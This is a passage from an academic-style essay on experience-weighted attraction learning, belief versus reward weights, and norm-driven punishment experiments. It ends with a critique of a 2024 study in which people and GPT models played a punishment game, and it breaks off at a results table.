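The attractions then determine her next choice through the logistic choice rule. With two moves, the rule's input for the second move is *λ* × (*A*₂ − *A*₁), where *λ* measures how sensitive she is to the difference.

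The parameter *φ* controls how quickly old attractions fade. In a later survey, Camerer, Ho and Chong say that a low *φ* may reflect forgetting or a sensible decision to discard old information because the opponent is changing. Similarly, *ρ* controls how quickly the experience weight fades. Attractions are averages of past payoffs if *ρ* equals *φ*, and running totals if *ρ* is zero. Running totals can grow much larger and lock a player into one move.

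Particular settings turn the formula into the older models:

- *δ* = 0 and *ρ* = 0 give cumulative reinforcement, in which a player adds up the payoffs she received from each move.
- *δ* = 0 and *ρ* = *φ* give a version of reinforcement that averages instead of adding.
- *δ* = 1 and *ρ* = *φ* give weighted fictitious play. Within this family, *φ* = 1 is ordinary fictitious play and *φ* = 0 is Cournot best response.

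It is not obvious that the last setting should have anything to do with beliefs, since the formula never mentions a probability. But suppose a player does hold a credence *B*(*k*) that her opponent will make move *k*, and revises it by weighted counting. After each round, her new credence is

[*φ* × *N*(*t* − 1) × old *B*(*k*) + 1 if he made move *k*, or 0 if he did not] / *N*(*t*)

She calculates the expected payoff of her own move *j* by multiplying her credence in each of his moves by what *j* earns against it, then adding the results. The old credences give the old expected payoff, and the ones and zeros give *π*_j(*t*), the payoff of *j* against the move he actually made. The result is the EWA formula with *δ* = 1. A player who reinforces every move by what it would have earned therefore behaves exactly like one who forms beliefs and calculates expected payoffs, provided her initial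 attractions match some initial belief.

Whether attractions average or accumulate also affects whether play converges. Longer memory helps players reach equilibrium in fictitious play but hinders them in replicator dynamics, another standard model of learning. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017) traces the difference to the two growth rates in EWA. When experience and attractions grow at the same rate, a player with a long memory gives each new payoff less weight, so her behaviour becomes steadier. When experience grows more slowly than attractions, long memory no longer has this effect.

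### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a player chooses Top or Bottom and her opponent chooses Left or Right. Top earns her 4 points against Left and 2 against Right. Bottom earns her 0 against Left and 6 against Right. She initially thinks Left and Right are equally likely, so each of her moves has an expected payoff of 3, and we start both attractions at 3. *N* starts at 1, and *φ*, *ρ* and *λ* all equal 1, so that only *δ* varies.

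In round 1, she plays Top and he plays Right. She receives 2 points and would have received 6 from Bottom. The experience weight rises to 2. The attraction of Top becomes (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 whatever the value of *δ*, because she chose Top. The attraction of Bottom becomes (3 + 6*δ*) / 2.

In round 2, she plays Top again and he plays Left. She receives 4 points and would have received nothing from Bottom. The experience weight rises to 3. Top's attraction becomes (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3, and Bottom's falls to two thirds of what it was.

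| *δ* | Top, Bottom after round 1 | Chance of Bottom in round 2 | Top, Bottom after round 2 | Chance of Bottom in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reinforcement) | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.27 | 3, 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 3 | 0.62 | 3, 2 | 0.27 |
| 1 (fictitious play) | 2.5, 4.5 | 0.88 | 3, 3 | 0.50 |

After round 1, the reinforcement learner leans towards Top, which has just given her a payoff. The fictitious player now thinks there is a 75% chance that her opponent will play Right, so she strongly prefers Bottom. By the end of round 2, her opponent has made each move once, so her credences are back at 50% and she is indifferent. The reinforcement learner now leans towards Top even more strongly, because she has never received anything from Bottom.

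With *ρ* = 0 and *δ* = 0, payoffs would accumulate instead. Top's attraction would be 9 and Bottom's would still be 3, so the chance of choosing Bottom in round 3 would be about 0.002.

### Estimates of *δ*

Camerer and Ho fitted their model to three sets of experimental data, using part of each to estimate the parameters and the rest to test the predictions. The estimates of *δ* were generally around 0.50, so a forgone payoff influenced players about half as much as a received one. The estimates of *φ* were mostly between 0.8 and 1, and those of *ρ* ranged from 0 to *φ*. The hybrid generally outperformed both older models, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

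The working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reports that, of the older models, reinforcement often fitted the data used for estimation better than belief learning did but predicted the remaining data worse.

Although 0.50 is a typical value for the weight *δ*, it varies a good deal from game to game. When Camerer and colleagues plotted the estimates from 20 data sets, with one axis for each parameter, the points were scattered across the whole space. The estimates for many of the games in which the equilibrium requires players to randomize clustered near averaged reinforcement, with a low *δ*. Researchers therefore can't safely apply an estimate from one experiment to a new one.

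The models' accuracy also varies between games. Camerer and colleagues fitted each model to 70% of the participants in seven kinds of game, then predicted the choices of the other 30%. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Game | Random guessing | Reinforcement | Belief learning | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide (coordination, very sensitive to starting point) | 7 | 45 | 25 | 47 |
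| Median action (coordination in a group) | 14 | 74 | 82 | 79 |
| Beauty contest (guessing a fraction of the average guess) | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Price matching | 0.8 | 41 | 36 | 43 |
| Games with a randomizing equilibrium | 21 | 33 | 34 | 36 |
| Patent race | 18 | 65 | 53 | 65 |
| Entry into two markets | 50 | 70 | 66 | 70 |

Reinforcement beat belief learning in four games and lost in three. It also did better in four games on log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model made each choice, but these were not the same four, because the order reverses in the price-matching game and in the games with a randomizing equilibrium. EWA had the best log-likelihood in four games, reinforcement in two, and belief learning in none. EWA has five parameters and each of its rivals has two, but the extra parameters should not help it much here, since the models had to predict the choices of new people.

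Camerer and colleagues then tried to explain why the parameters vary. Their "self-tuning" version of the model replaces most of the free parameters with formulas based on a player's experience. The main formula measures surprise, *S*, by comparing how often the opponent has made each move overall with what he did in the latest round, and adding up the squared differences. The decay parameter is *φ* = 1 − *S*/2. If the opponent makes the same move nine times and a new one in round 10, the overall frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the latest ones are 0 and 1, and *S* is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. So *φ* falls to 0.19, and the player discards most of what she has learned.

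In this version, *δ* equals *φ* divided by the number of moves that players randomize over in equilibrium, or by 1 if they don't randomize. A steady opponent therefore makes a player learn more from beliefs, and a sudden change pushes her back towards whatever she has been doing. When the researchers fitted one set of parameters, apart from the sensitivity *λ*, to all seven games, the self-tuning version predicted 51% of choices correctly, compared with 49% for ordinary EWA, 46% for reinforcement and 40% for belief learning. The advantage over ordinary EWA is small, but the self-tuning version does not treat *δ* as a fixed trait of a person.

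### What *δ* weighs

It is tempting to read *δ* as the weight on belief and 1 − *δ* as the weight on reward, and there is something to this. In the worked example, the attraction of each move is exactly

*δ* × (expected payoff under her beliefs) + (1 − *δ*) × (reinforcement score)

After round 1, Bottom has an attraction of 4.5 for the fictitious player, 1.5 for the reinforcement learner, and 3, halfway, for the player with *δ* = 0.5. The model is additive, like the one Rouault and colleagues fitted to the slot machines. Both terms are in points, so their weights can be compared directly.

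*δ* sets the relative weight of two sources of learning. It doesn't measure how much money a player would give up for a belief. The fictitious player, with *δ* = 1, cares only about points. She uses her beliefs to predict which move will earn the most, and she wouldn't give up a single point for the sake of a belief. A *δ* of 0.5 means that 6 points a player missed affect her as much as 3 points she received, not that she would give up 3 points for anything. A high *δ* doesn't make her less greedy either, since in many situations attending to forgone payoffs would earn her more.

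Measuring an exchange rate between belief and reward requires a choice in which the player can get more of one only by giving up some of the other, as when an observer pays to punish. These games don't require that trade-off. Even if every study had found *δ* close to 1, this would show that people learn by predicting their opponents, but not how much money they would sacrifice for a conviction.

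### Recovering the weights from choices

Fitting software will return an estimate of *δ* even when the choices don't contain enough information to determine it. Researchers can check for this problem with a test called parameter recovery. They simulate players who follow the model with a chosen value of *δ*, say 0.5, then fit the model to the simulated choices and see whether the estimate is close to 0.5. The test is most useful when it covers a range of values and has as many players and rounds as the real experiment. Rouault and colleagues used simulations to test a related question, whether the right model fits best.

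The worked example shows how recovery can fail. After round 1, a player with *δ* = 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1 chooses Bottom with probability 0.62, and so does a player with *δ* = 1 and a sensitivity of 0.25. The second player attends fully to forgone payoffs but responds only weakly to any payoff. Their probabilities of choosing Bottom first differ after round 2, at 0.27 and 0.50. Even then, choosing Top in round 3 is only about 1.5 times as probable for the first player as for the second. The forgone payoff in round 2 was zero, so *δ* had no effect on that update. An experiment in which players mostly choose well and rarely miss a large payoff will contain little information about *δ*, however long it runs.

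In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated players who followed known learning rules and checked whether four standard statistical approaches could identify the rules. All four had difficulty. Camerer and colleagues interpret the simulation studies, including Salmon's, more favourably. They say that if a simpler model had produced the data, EWA estimates would generally reveal it in many games with reasonable sample sizes.

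Salmon takes a bleaker view in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, where he describes his earlier result as showing that typical tests have little power to reject incorrect models. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cited the same finding in *Learning and Equilibrium* as one reason for leaving most of this literature out of their review. The sensible response is probably to ask for a recovery test in each game. For example, James and Reagle (2008), in *Experience Weighted Attraction in the First Price Auction and Becker DeGroot Marschak*, examined whether the parameters can probably be recovered in two kinds of auction, where learning might explain behaviour that economists usually attribute to risk aversion.

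A model with poorly determined weights can still predict well, because different sets of weights that fit the data may make nearly the same predictions. In 2024, Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder simulated a simple learning model to predict how often people cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It predicted new data at least as well as more complicated models and machine-learning methods. Predicting well may be enough for forecasting, but it is not enough to determine whether people rely more on beliefs or on past payoffs.

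### Pooling people who differ

Researchers often fit one set of parameters to everyone in an experiment. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that when people differ, this can produce a severe bias in favour of reinforcement over belief learning. The bias affects both comparisons of fit between the two accounts and estimates of the relative importance of each kind of learning within a hybrid such as EWA.

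Such a bias can arise even when nobody learns. If one person plays Top 80% of the time out of habit and another plays it 20% of the time, each person's last move doesn't help predict their next. But in their pooled choices, a Top is followed by another Top 68% of the time, while a Bottom is followed by a Top only 32% of the time. This happens because a Top probably came from the first person, but it looks as if making a move strengthens the tendency to make it again.

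A reinforcement term can fit this pattern because it depends on the player's own past moves, but a belief term can't because it depends on the opponent's moves. So a hybrid model fitted to the pooled data will tend to attribute differences between people to reinforcement, which makes its estimate of *δ* too low.

Camerer and colleagues cite an earlier version of Wilcox's result as a possible reason why low values of *δ* often fit well in games with a randomizing equilibrium. These are the same games that clustered near reinforcement in their plot. The problem could also affect the original estimates of around 0.50. In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, Camerer and Ho (1998) describe their initial research as treating all players as a single representative agent with constant parameters. They then allowed for two groups of players and for parameters that change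 over time.

There is good evidence that people differ in how they learn. *Unobserved heterogeneity and equilibrium* (2004) describes an experiment with a simple two-person game in which different learning models predict different behaviour. The players clearly differed, but they followed only a few decision rules between them. Salmon's later experiment suggests that individual players also change their rule as they play. If so, even a separate *δ* for each person would be an average over several rules. Wilcox found that methods that let parameters vary between people greatly reduce the bias, even when they make the wrong assumptions about how the parameters vary.

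### Asking players what they believe

Another weakness of all these estimates is that nobody has observed the players' beliefs. The researcher assumes that players form beliefs by counting past moves, then tests whether their choices fit those beliefs. If the fit is poor, the players may not be using beliefs, or they may be using beliefs formed some other way.

*Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* argues that the usual comparison between reinforcement and belief models is unfair because it doesn't give each model the data it needs. Reinforcement models need only a record of moves and payoffs, which every experiment provides. Belief models need the players' beliefs about their opponents.

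In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter measured players' beliefs directly. Participants played a two-move game repeatedly. Before each round, they stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was, and they were paid for accuracy under a scoring rule. Their stated beliefs swung widely from round to round, unlike the beliefs implied by fictitious play, which follow a running count of the opponent's past moves and would have barely changed. Players chose the best reply to their own stated belief about three quarters of the time. A belief-learning model that used the stated beliefs fitted their choices better than either reinforcement or EWA.

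Belief learning may therefore have performed poorly in the earlier results because of its assumption about counting, rather than because players fail to act on beliefs. A player who realizes that her opponent is learning too has good reason not to rely on counts, since she will expect him to adapt. She may even choose moves to influence what he learns. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) added players of this kind to EWA and found that the model then described and predicted behaviour better.

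Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker found much less agreement between people's stated beliefs and their moves in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their participants played 14 games, each with three moves per player, and also stated what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Random errors did not explain the mismatch. Even with a statistical model that allowed for noise, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that actions and statements came from the same beliefs. People seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose moves.

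The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Random choice would produce the best reply half the time in Nyarko and Schotter's two-move game, but only a third of the time in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's three-move games. Nyarko and Schotter's participants also played the same game repeatedly, while Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's played a series of unfamiliar ones. But in 2009 Pedro Rey-Biel reported best replies to stated beliefs in 67% of choices, in ten one-shot games that also had three moves per player. So unfamiliarity alone does not make people ignore their stated beliefs, and how closely they follow them seems to depend on the particular games.

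Asking for a belief can also change the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which one move, X, earns a player 60 whatever happens, while the other, Y, earns 80 if the opponent goes left and 10 if he goes right. The opponent always earns more by going left, so Y is the better choice for anyone who thinks about his position. Someone who assumes that he moves at random would expect only 45 from Y and choose X. Without any prompting, 70% of players chose X. When the experimenters first asked them what the opponent would do, 70% chose Y. (Elif Akata and colleagues later found that the language model GPT-4 also plays differently in some repeated games when asked to predict the other player first.)

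Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking players for their beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on play in their experiment. Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox did find an effect in 2009, in a repeated game where one player's payoffs were very uneven. Asking for beliefs with a scoring rule changed how that player acted in the early rounds, but didn't change her opponent's play. Simply asking which move she expected had no such effect. In their data, beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves predicted choices better than stated beliefs did, the reverse of what Nyarko and Schotter had found.

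## Fairness and social norms against money in human choices

Unlike players in those repeated games, observers who can pay to punish an unfair split must choose between keeping money and acting on a norm.

In research on such choices, "belief" can mean a normative belief or a belief about what other people do or approve of. The second kind is strictly a credence, since a survey could check it, but it influences people because they want to fit in or avoid disapproval, not because it changes their odds of a payoff. "Reward" here means the money or points at stake in the current decision.

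### Paying to punish a stranger

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) ran the standard experiment in *Third-party punishment and social norms*. They put 66 students in Zurich into groups of three. One student, the dictator, had 100 points and could transfer up to 50 of them to a recipient who had none. The third student, the observer, had 50 points, worth 15 Swiss francs. Each point the observer gave up took 3 points from the dictator. The students played once and anonymously, and the instructions mentioned "deduction points" but never punishment. Before learning what the dictator had done, each observer stated how much she would deduct for each possible transfer.

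About 60% of the 22 observers punished the dictator at each transfer below 50 points. When he gave nothing, the observers spent an average of 14 points (4.20 francs) on punishing him, which cost him 42 points. This average fell by 2.8 points for every additional 10 points he transferred and was close to zero for an equal split. The dictator still gained slightly by keeping more, since he lost only 8.4 of every additional 10 points he kept to punishment. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, note that this gain may be an artefact of having only one observer.

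Observers were less willing to pay in a second experiment, which used a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each chose whether to keep 10 points or hand them to the other, and the researchers tripled any points handed over. A player always earned more by keeping the points, but both did better if both handed them over than if neither did. When one player kept his points and the other did not, 11 of 24 observers punished him, giving up about 7 of their 40 points. When both players kept their points, only 5 of the 24 punished. So observers treated keeping the points as a worse violation if the other player had cooperated, but even then more than half kept their money instead of punishing.

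People pay much more to punish when they are the victims. In a further experiment, a dictator who kept 10 more points lost 13.6 points to punishment by his own recipient but only 6.2 to punishment by someone from another group. A victim may be taking revenge, though, so the smaller payment by an outsider is better evidence of a norm. (Lei and colleagues later built BREM for a game of this kind.)

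### Inequality as a cost

The price of punishment was always the same in these experiments, so the data alone do not give an exchange rate between fairness and money. A model can fill the gap. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike both having less than others and having more. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, write the utility of a person with payoff *x* as

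U = *x* − *α* × Σ max(*x*_j − *x*, 0) − *β* × Σ max(*x* − *x*_j, 0)

where *x*_j is the payoff of another player and the sums run over all the others. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of her, and the second how far they are behind. Fehr and Schmidt also divide each sum by the number of other players, which only rescales the weights. Since everything is in points, *α* and *β* are already exchange rates. With *α* = 0.4, being a point behind someone is as bad for her as losing 0.4 points.

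Suppose a dictator keeps all 100 points and the observer has *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3. If she does nothing, she is 50 points behind the dictator and 50 ahead of the recipient, so her utility is 50 − 20 − 15 = 15. If she gives up 10 points to punish the dictator, she has 40 and he has 70. She is then 30 behind him and 40 ahead of the recipient, so punishing him raises her utility to 40 − 12 − 12 = 16.

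Each point she gives up narrows the dictator's lead over her by 2 points and her own lead over the recipient by 1, so punishing raises her utility whenever 2*α* + *β* is greater than 1. This holds until she has spent 25 points, when she and the dictator have 25 each. Spending more would only push him below her. The model therefore predicts that an observer will spend either nothing or 25 points.

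If 60% of observers were above this threshold, the average spent would be 15 points, close to the 14 that Fehr and Fischbacher found. The model also predicts that the average falls by 3 points for every additional 10 transferred, and it fell by 2.8. However, the model can match these averages without matching what individuals do. Wu and colleagues point out that people often punish without fully restoring equality, which this formula does not allow.

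The prisoner's dilemma is a bigger problem for it. When both players kept their points, they had 25 each and the observer had 40. Punishing either of them cost her money and widened her lead, yet a fifth of observers did it. This is hard to explain unless they objected to what the players had done, whatever the resulting payoffs. Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand reported further evidence for this in 2016. Observers with less money envied selfish dictators more, but they did not punish significantly more.

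### Measuring a norm separately from behaviour

Explaining people's choices by a dislike of inequality is also somewhat circular if that dislike was inferred from the same choices. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, avoided this by measuring the norm in one group and the behaviour in another.

They asked 199 people to read about a dictator game and rate each possible action on a four-step scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They paid a rater $5 or $10 if her rating of a randomly selected action matched the most common rating in her session, rather than asking for her own opinion. This let them check her rating against the other raters' answers, whereas they would have had no fact to check a personal conviction against. The method therefore measures a shared view of what is appropriate, which an individual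 rater may privately reject.

Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the game. In the giving version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the taking version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, for outcomes that leave the dictator with at least half.

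| Dictator ends with | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Another 106 students then played the dictator's role in one version or the other for real money. The researchers fitted an additive formula to their choices, using the logistic choice rule extended to eleven options:

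value = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × appropriateness rating

Going from the bottom of the appropriateness scale to the top raises the rating by 2, which is worth 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or $5.66.

That is enough to make someone share in the taking version but not in the giving version. In the giving version, the equal split rates 1.67 higher than keeping everything. This gap is worth $4.73, slightly less than the $5 that sharing costs. In the taking version, the gap is 1.83, worth $5.18, which is slightly more than the cost. The students' choices shifted in the same direction. Excluding the few students who gave away more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. A formula based only on final payoffs, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, cannot explain this difference.

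Still, about 30% of students left the recipient with nothing in each version, and 77% kept more than half in the giving version. The formula underestimates selfishness in the giving version. It implies that keeping everything should be about 1.2 times as common as splitting equally, but it was twice as common.

People choose money over sharing even more often when they can avoid the situation. In an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, some dictators could decline to play, keep $10, and leave the recipient unaware that there had been anything to share. Most of them did, and average sharing fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters gave this exit −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing and keeping everything. At the exchange rate of $5.68 that Krupka and Weber estimated from these data, the better rating is worth about $2. The dictators may have cared about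 norms as much as anyone else, but the exit let them keep the money while violating those norms much less.

Krupka and Weber conclude that the willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour is fairly stable, and estimate it at $4.95 when they pool three experiments. But the estimate was only $2.67 in one of the three, by John List, where some dictators could also take a dollar from the recipient. That experiment had just 70 dictators, but its estimate differs from each of the other two by more than twice the combined standard error. The ratings of appropriateness may be more stable than the willingness to pay. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, obtained similar ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties.

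### Norms that change with behaviour

Krupka and Weber treat the norm as fixed while people decide. Over weeks or years, though, people's convictions may adjust to what they and others do. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) models this process. In the model, a person's actions, attitudes and beliefs about other group members change together in response to material payoffs, peers and an external authority such as a government or a church.

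*Modelling social norms* reviews models of this kind. In most of them, people choose the action with the highest utility, and their beliefs then shift according to simple linear rules. A belief may move towards what peers think, what an authority promotes, or how the person has behaved. The last of these represents cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's convictions, which people can reduce by changing the conviction.

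A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the weights. Suppose a villager takes fish from a shared lake. Taking 20 a day would earn her the most, she thinks 8 is the right number, and she expects others to take 12. If the cost of departing from each of these targets rises with the square of the distance, her best choice is a weighted average of them:

catch = 0.2 × (most profitable catch) + 0.5 × (personal norm) + 0.3 × (expected catch of others)

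She takes 4 + 4 + 3.6 = 11.6 fish. The weights are comparable because each target is a number of fish, and her personal norm clearly has more weight than money.

But she has now taken more than she thinks right. Suppose her norm moves a tenth of the way towards her behaviour, to 8.36. The next day she takes slightly more, and her norm moves again. If everyone in the village is like her and expectations follow what people do, this continues until the norm, the expectation and the catch all reach 20. Money has a weight of only 0.2 in each decision, but it fully determines the long-run outcome because nothing else in the example stays fixed.

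An authority can stop the drift. If it promotes a catch of 5, and the villagers' norms are drawn towards that number as strongly as towards their own behaviour, the catch settles at about 11.7. This fits Gavrilets's general prediction that a group's long-term averages depend largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values an authority promotes. So a large belief weight in today's decisions does not show that belief will outweigh reward over time.

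Denis Tverskoi, Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues estimated weights of this kind in *Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs* (2023). In their 35-day online experiment, participants took from a common resource, and some received messages promoting the level of use that was best for the group. Their model separates the material payoff, a participant's personal norm, what she expects her peers to do and what she thinks they consider right. Personal norms and conformity with peers' expected behaviour influenced decisions most. Material benefits and beliefs about what peers approved of had less influence. The weights varied from person to person but differed little between men and women.

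Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, applied the theory to four long experiments in China and Spain. Material considerations again had little influence. They had the smallest weight of all the factors, and personal norms tended to have the largest. How sensitive participants were to messages, and how that sensitivity related to conformity, varied with culture.

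These are among the most direct findings that belief outweighs reward, and they come from several weeks of decisions instead of a single choice. However, they rely on norms reported by the same people whose behaviour the norms are meant to explain. If a participant takes a lot because it pays and then comes to think that taking a lot is acceptable, her stated norm will predict her next decision very well, even though money started the process. Including cognitive dissonance in the model helps, but the estimates then depend on the model describing dissonance correctly. Krupka and Weber avoid the problem by using a separate group of raters, but their method assigns everyone the same norm.

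### What happens as the price rises

The experiment by Wu and colleagues varied the price of acting on a norm more systematically than the others. Participants saw how one player had divided 100 tokens with another. Each participant had 50 tokens and could accept or decline an offer to intervene at a stated price between 10 and 50 tokens. Depending on the trial, intervening either took tokens from the player who had made the division or gave tokens to the other player. The amount taken or given was 1.5 or 3 times the price. Each person made 300 decisions. The researchers ran the experiment with 157 students in a Beijing laboratory and then with 1,258 online participants from more than 60 countries.

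The laboratory participants accepted only 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish. Raising the price by one standard deviation, about 14 tokens, divided the odds of intervening by about 8. Making the division more unfair by moving about 14 more tokens to the player who made it, also one standard deviation, multiplied the odds by 5. Price therefore affected the observed choices more than unfairness did, although a narrower range of prices might have reversed the order.

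To explain the choices, the researchers added seven motives to self-interest:

- a dislike of having less than others
- a dislike of having more than others
- a dislike of the victim having less than the person who treated them unfairly
- a concern for the total payoff of the other two players
- a preference for reversing their positions, so that the victim ends up ahead
- a tendency to disregard the existing inequality when intervening is expensive
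- a tendency to disregard the inequality that would remain after an expensive intervention

The first two are Fehr and Schmidt's. The last two are new, and they change how belief and reward combine. When a person considers doing nothing, the model multiplies the inequality between the other two players by

2 / (1 + e^(*η* × price / 50))

where *η* measures how strongly the price affects her. With *η* = 2, the factor is 0.80 at a price of 10 tokens and 0.24 at a price of 50. A gap of 60 tokens between the other players therefore affects her like a gap of 48 when intervening is cheap and like a gap of 14 when it is expensive. She loses more money by intervening at the higher price, and she also behaves as if there were less unfairness to correct. Because the normative term now depends on the price, no single exchange rate describes her.

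Wu and colleagues compared seven models. The first assumed a fixed probability of intervening, the second included only self-interest, and each later model added one group of motives. They scored the models using AIC corrected for sample size. Each addition improved the fit, and the full model did best in both experiments. When they simulated choices from the simpler models, the full model never scored best. This is good evidence that one or two motives are not enough to explain the choices. It is weaker evidence on how much each motive matters, because the improvement from adding a motive can depend on which others are already in the model.

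The averages also hide large differences between people. In the laboratory, 35% of participants intervened often, especially when the inequality was high and the price fairly low. Another 18% also intervened often, but they preferred helping to punishing and paid little attention to inequality or price. The remaining 47% barely intervened unless the price was minimal. In the online experiment, the full model did not describe 39% of participants well. Many of these people responded only to the price or seemed to choose at random, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to low engagement.

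### Small stakes and the presence of an audience

The norm may look strong in these experiments because following it costs so little. Observers in Zurich gave up about 4 francs to punish the most selfish splits, and an equal split cost Krupka and Weber's dictators $5. People might stop caring about fairness if it cost them a month's wages.

Taken literally, Krupka and Weber's formula implies that they would stop much sooner. Splitting $100 equally costs $50, while the norm would still be worth less than $5, so practically nobody should do it. But when Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed the effects of financial incentives across experiments in 1999, they found that raising the stakes most often left average behaviour unchanged, although it usually made behaviour less variable. In 2008 Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser reported that higher stakes had no significant effect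 on cooperation or punishment in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot.

These results largely answer the objection for moderate sums, but they are also evidence against people putting a fixed dollar value on the norm. If people share a similar fraction of a larger pot, they must be willing to give up more money for the norm as the stakes grow. The $5.66 figure is then better understood as a little over half of a $10 pot.

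People do seem to stop punishing unfairness when it costs them enough money. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested much larger sums in northeast India using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The pot ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As it grew, people became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes rejections were close to zero. These people were themselves the victims of the unfair split. Observers usually pay less than victims to punish, so they would probably stop punishing at lower stakes.

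Low prices do not guarantee generosity either. Wu and colleagues paid each laboratory participant 1 yuan per token for the average number of tokens left over in a random tenth of the trials. Accepting a single offer at the highest price therefore reduced a person's expected earnings by only about 0.17 yuan. Participants still turned down most offers, perhaps because they thought of the price in tokens or realized that the losses from accepting every time would add up.

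The other worry is that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. To guard against this, Krupka and Weber had each dictator divide the money between two envelopes alone in a hallway and put the recipient's envelope in a sealed box, so nobody could link a dictator to the amount given. In the giving version, the dictators still gave away $2.46 on average. They may have guessed what the study was about, but they could not earn anyone's approval by sharing.

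The evidence on third-party punishment is less reassuring. Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien found in 2007 that observers punished very little when their decisions were anonymous, and more when they knew that someone else, even just the experimenter, would find out. *Self-serving reward and punishment* also describes third parties who seem willing to pay to punish selfishness but are reluctant to do so in secret. Observers must therefore be paying partly to gain a good reputation. A formula that counts only money as reward will attribute that part of the payment to the norm and overestimate the belief weight.

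## The 2024 claim that beliefs count for more than rewards

In October 2024, Lei and colleagues posted the preprint *FairMindSim*. In the study, people and language models watched one player divide money unfairly and could give up some of their own to punish that player. To explain the choices, Lei and colleagues built the first version of BREM, the Belief-Reward Alignment Behavior Evolution Model, which has one weight, β₁, for belief and another, β₂, for reward. They reported that β₁ was larger than β₂ and concluded that beliefs matter more than rewards to both people and language models.

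The experiment revealed large differences between observers, but comparing β₁ with β₂ does not support the claim that beliefs count for more than rewards. Most of the problem comes from how the model defines its two terms, so running the same game with more people would not have fixed it.

### The 3-yuan game

The game with 10 points and a price between 1 and 9 comes from the 2026 conference version of this work. In the simpler 2024 game, the first player had 3 yuan to divide with the second in each of 20 rounds. If the observer accepted the division, she received 1 yuan. If she rejected it, she received nothing and the first player lost everything he had kept, while the second player's share stayed the same. Punishing therefore always cost 1 yuan, and an observer who never punished finished with 20 yuan.

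One hundred people played as observers, 50 in each of two conditions. In the rounds listed in the preprint's appendix, the first player kept 2.0 or 2.1 yuan in the milder condition and between 2.3 and 2.6 in the harsher one. The average severity in these rounds is about 0.35 in the milder condition and 0.64 in the harsher one, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the first player takes everything). None of the listed rounds is an even split, so they don't show how often an observer rejects a division when there is nothing to punish.

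The observers also rated their emotions in every round, before and after deciding. They used two scales from −100 to 100, one for how pleasant they felt and one for how alert.

Three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, played the same game. Each played it 100 times, once with a persona for each of the 100 people. The persona gave the person's age, gender and answers to two questionnaires, one with 28 statements about autistic traits and one with 20 about depression. It also included an instruction to set aside any awareness of being an AI and respond as that person would. Neither questionnaire covers fairness or money, so the persona contained little information about how much the person would pay to punish someone.

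The researchers also told the models that the game was about emotional responses to different ways of allocating money, and that they wanted to analyse "fairness perception". Fehr and Fischbacher took care never to mention punishment to their students. A language model trained on descriptions of such experiments could easily produce the behaviour those descriptions suggest. The models also had no real money at stake, since the yuan were only mentioned in the prompt.

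### Who punished and how often

Each group made 2,000 decisions. Every acceptance earned 1 yuan, so the number of yuan a group kept equals the number of times it accepted. The other decisions were punishments.

| Observers | Yuan kept, out of 2,000 | Decisions to punish |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,167 | 833 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,598 | 402 (20%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,606 | 394 (20%) |
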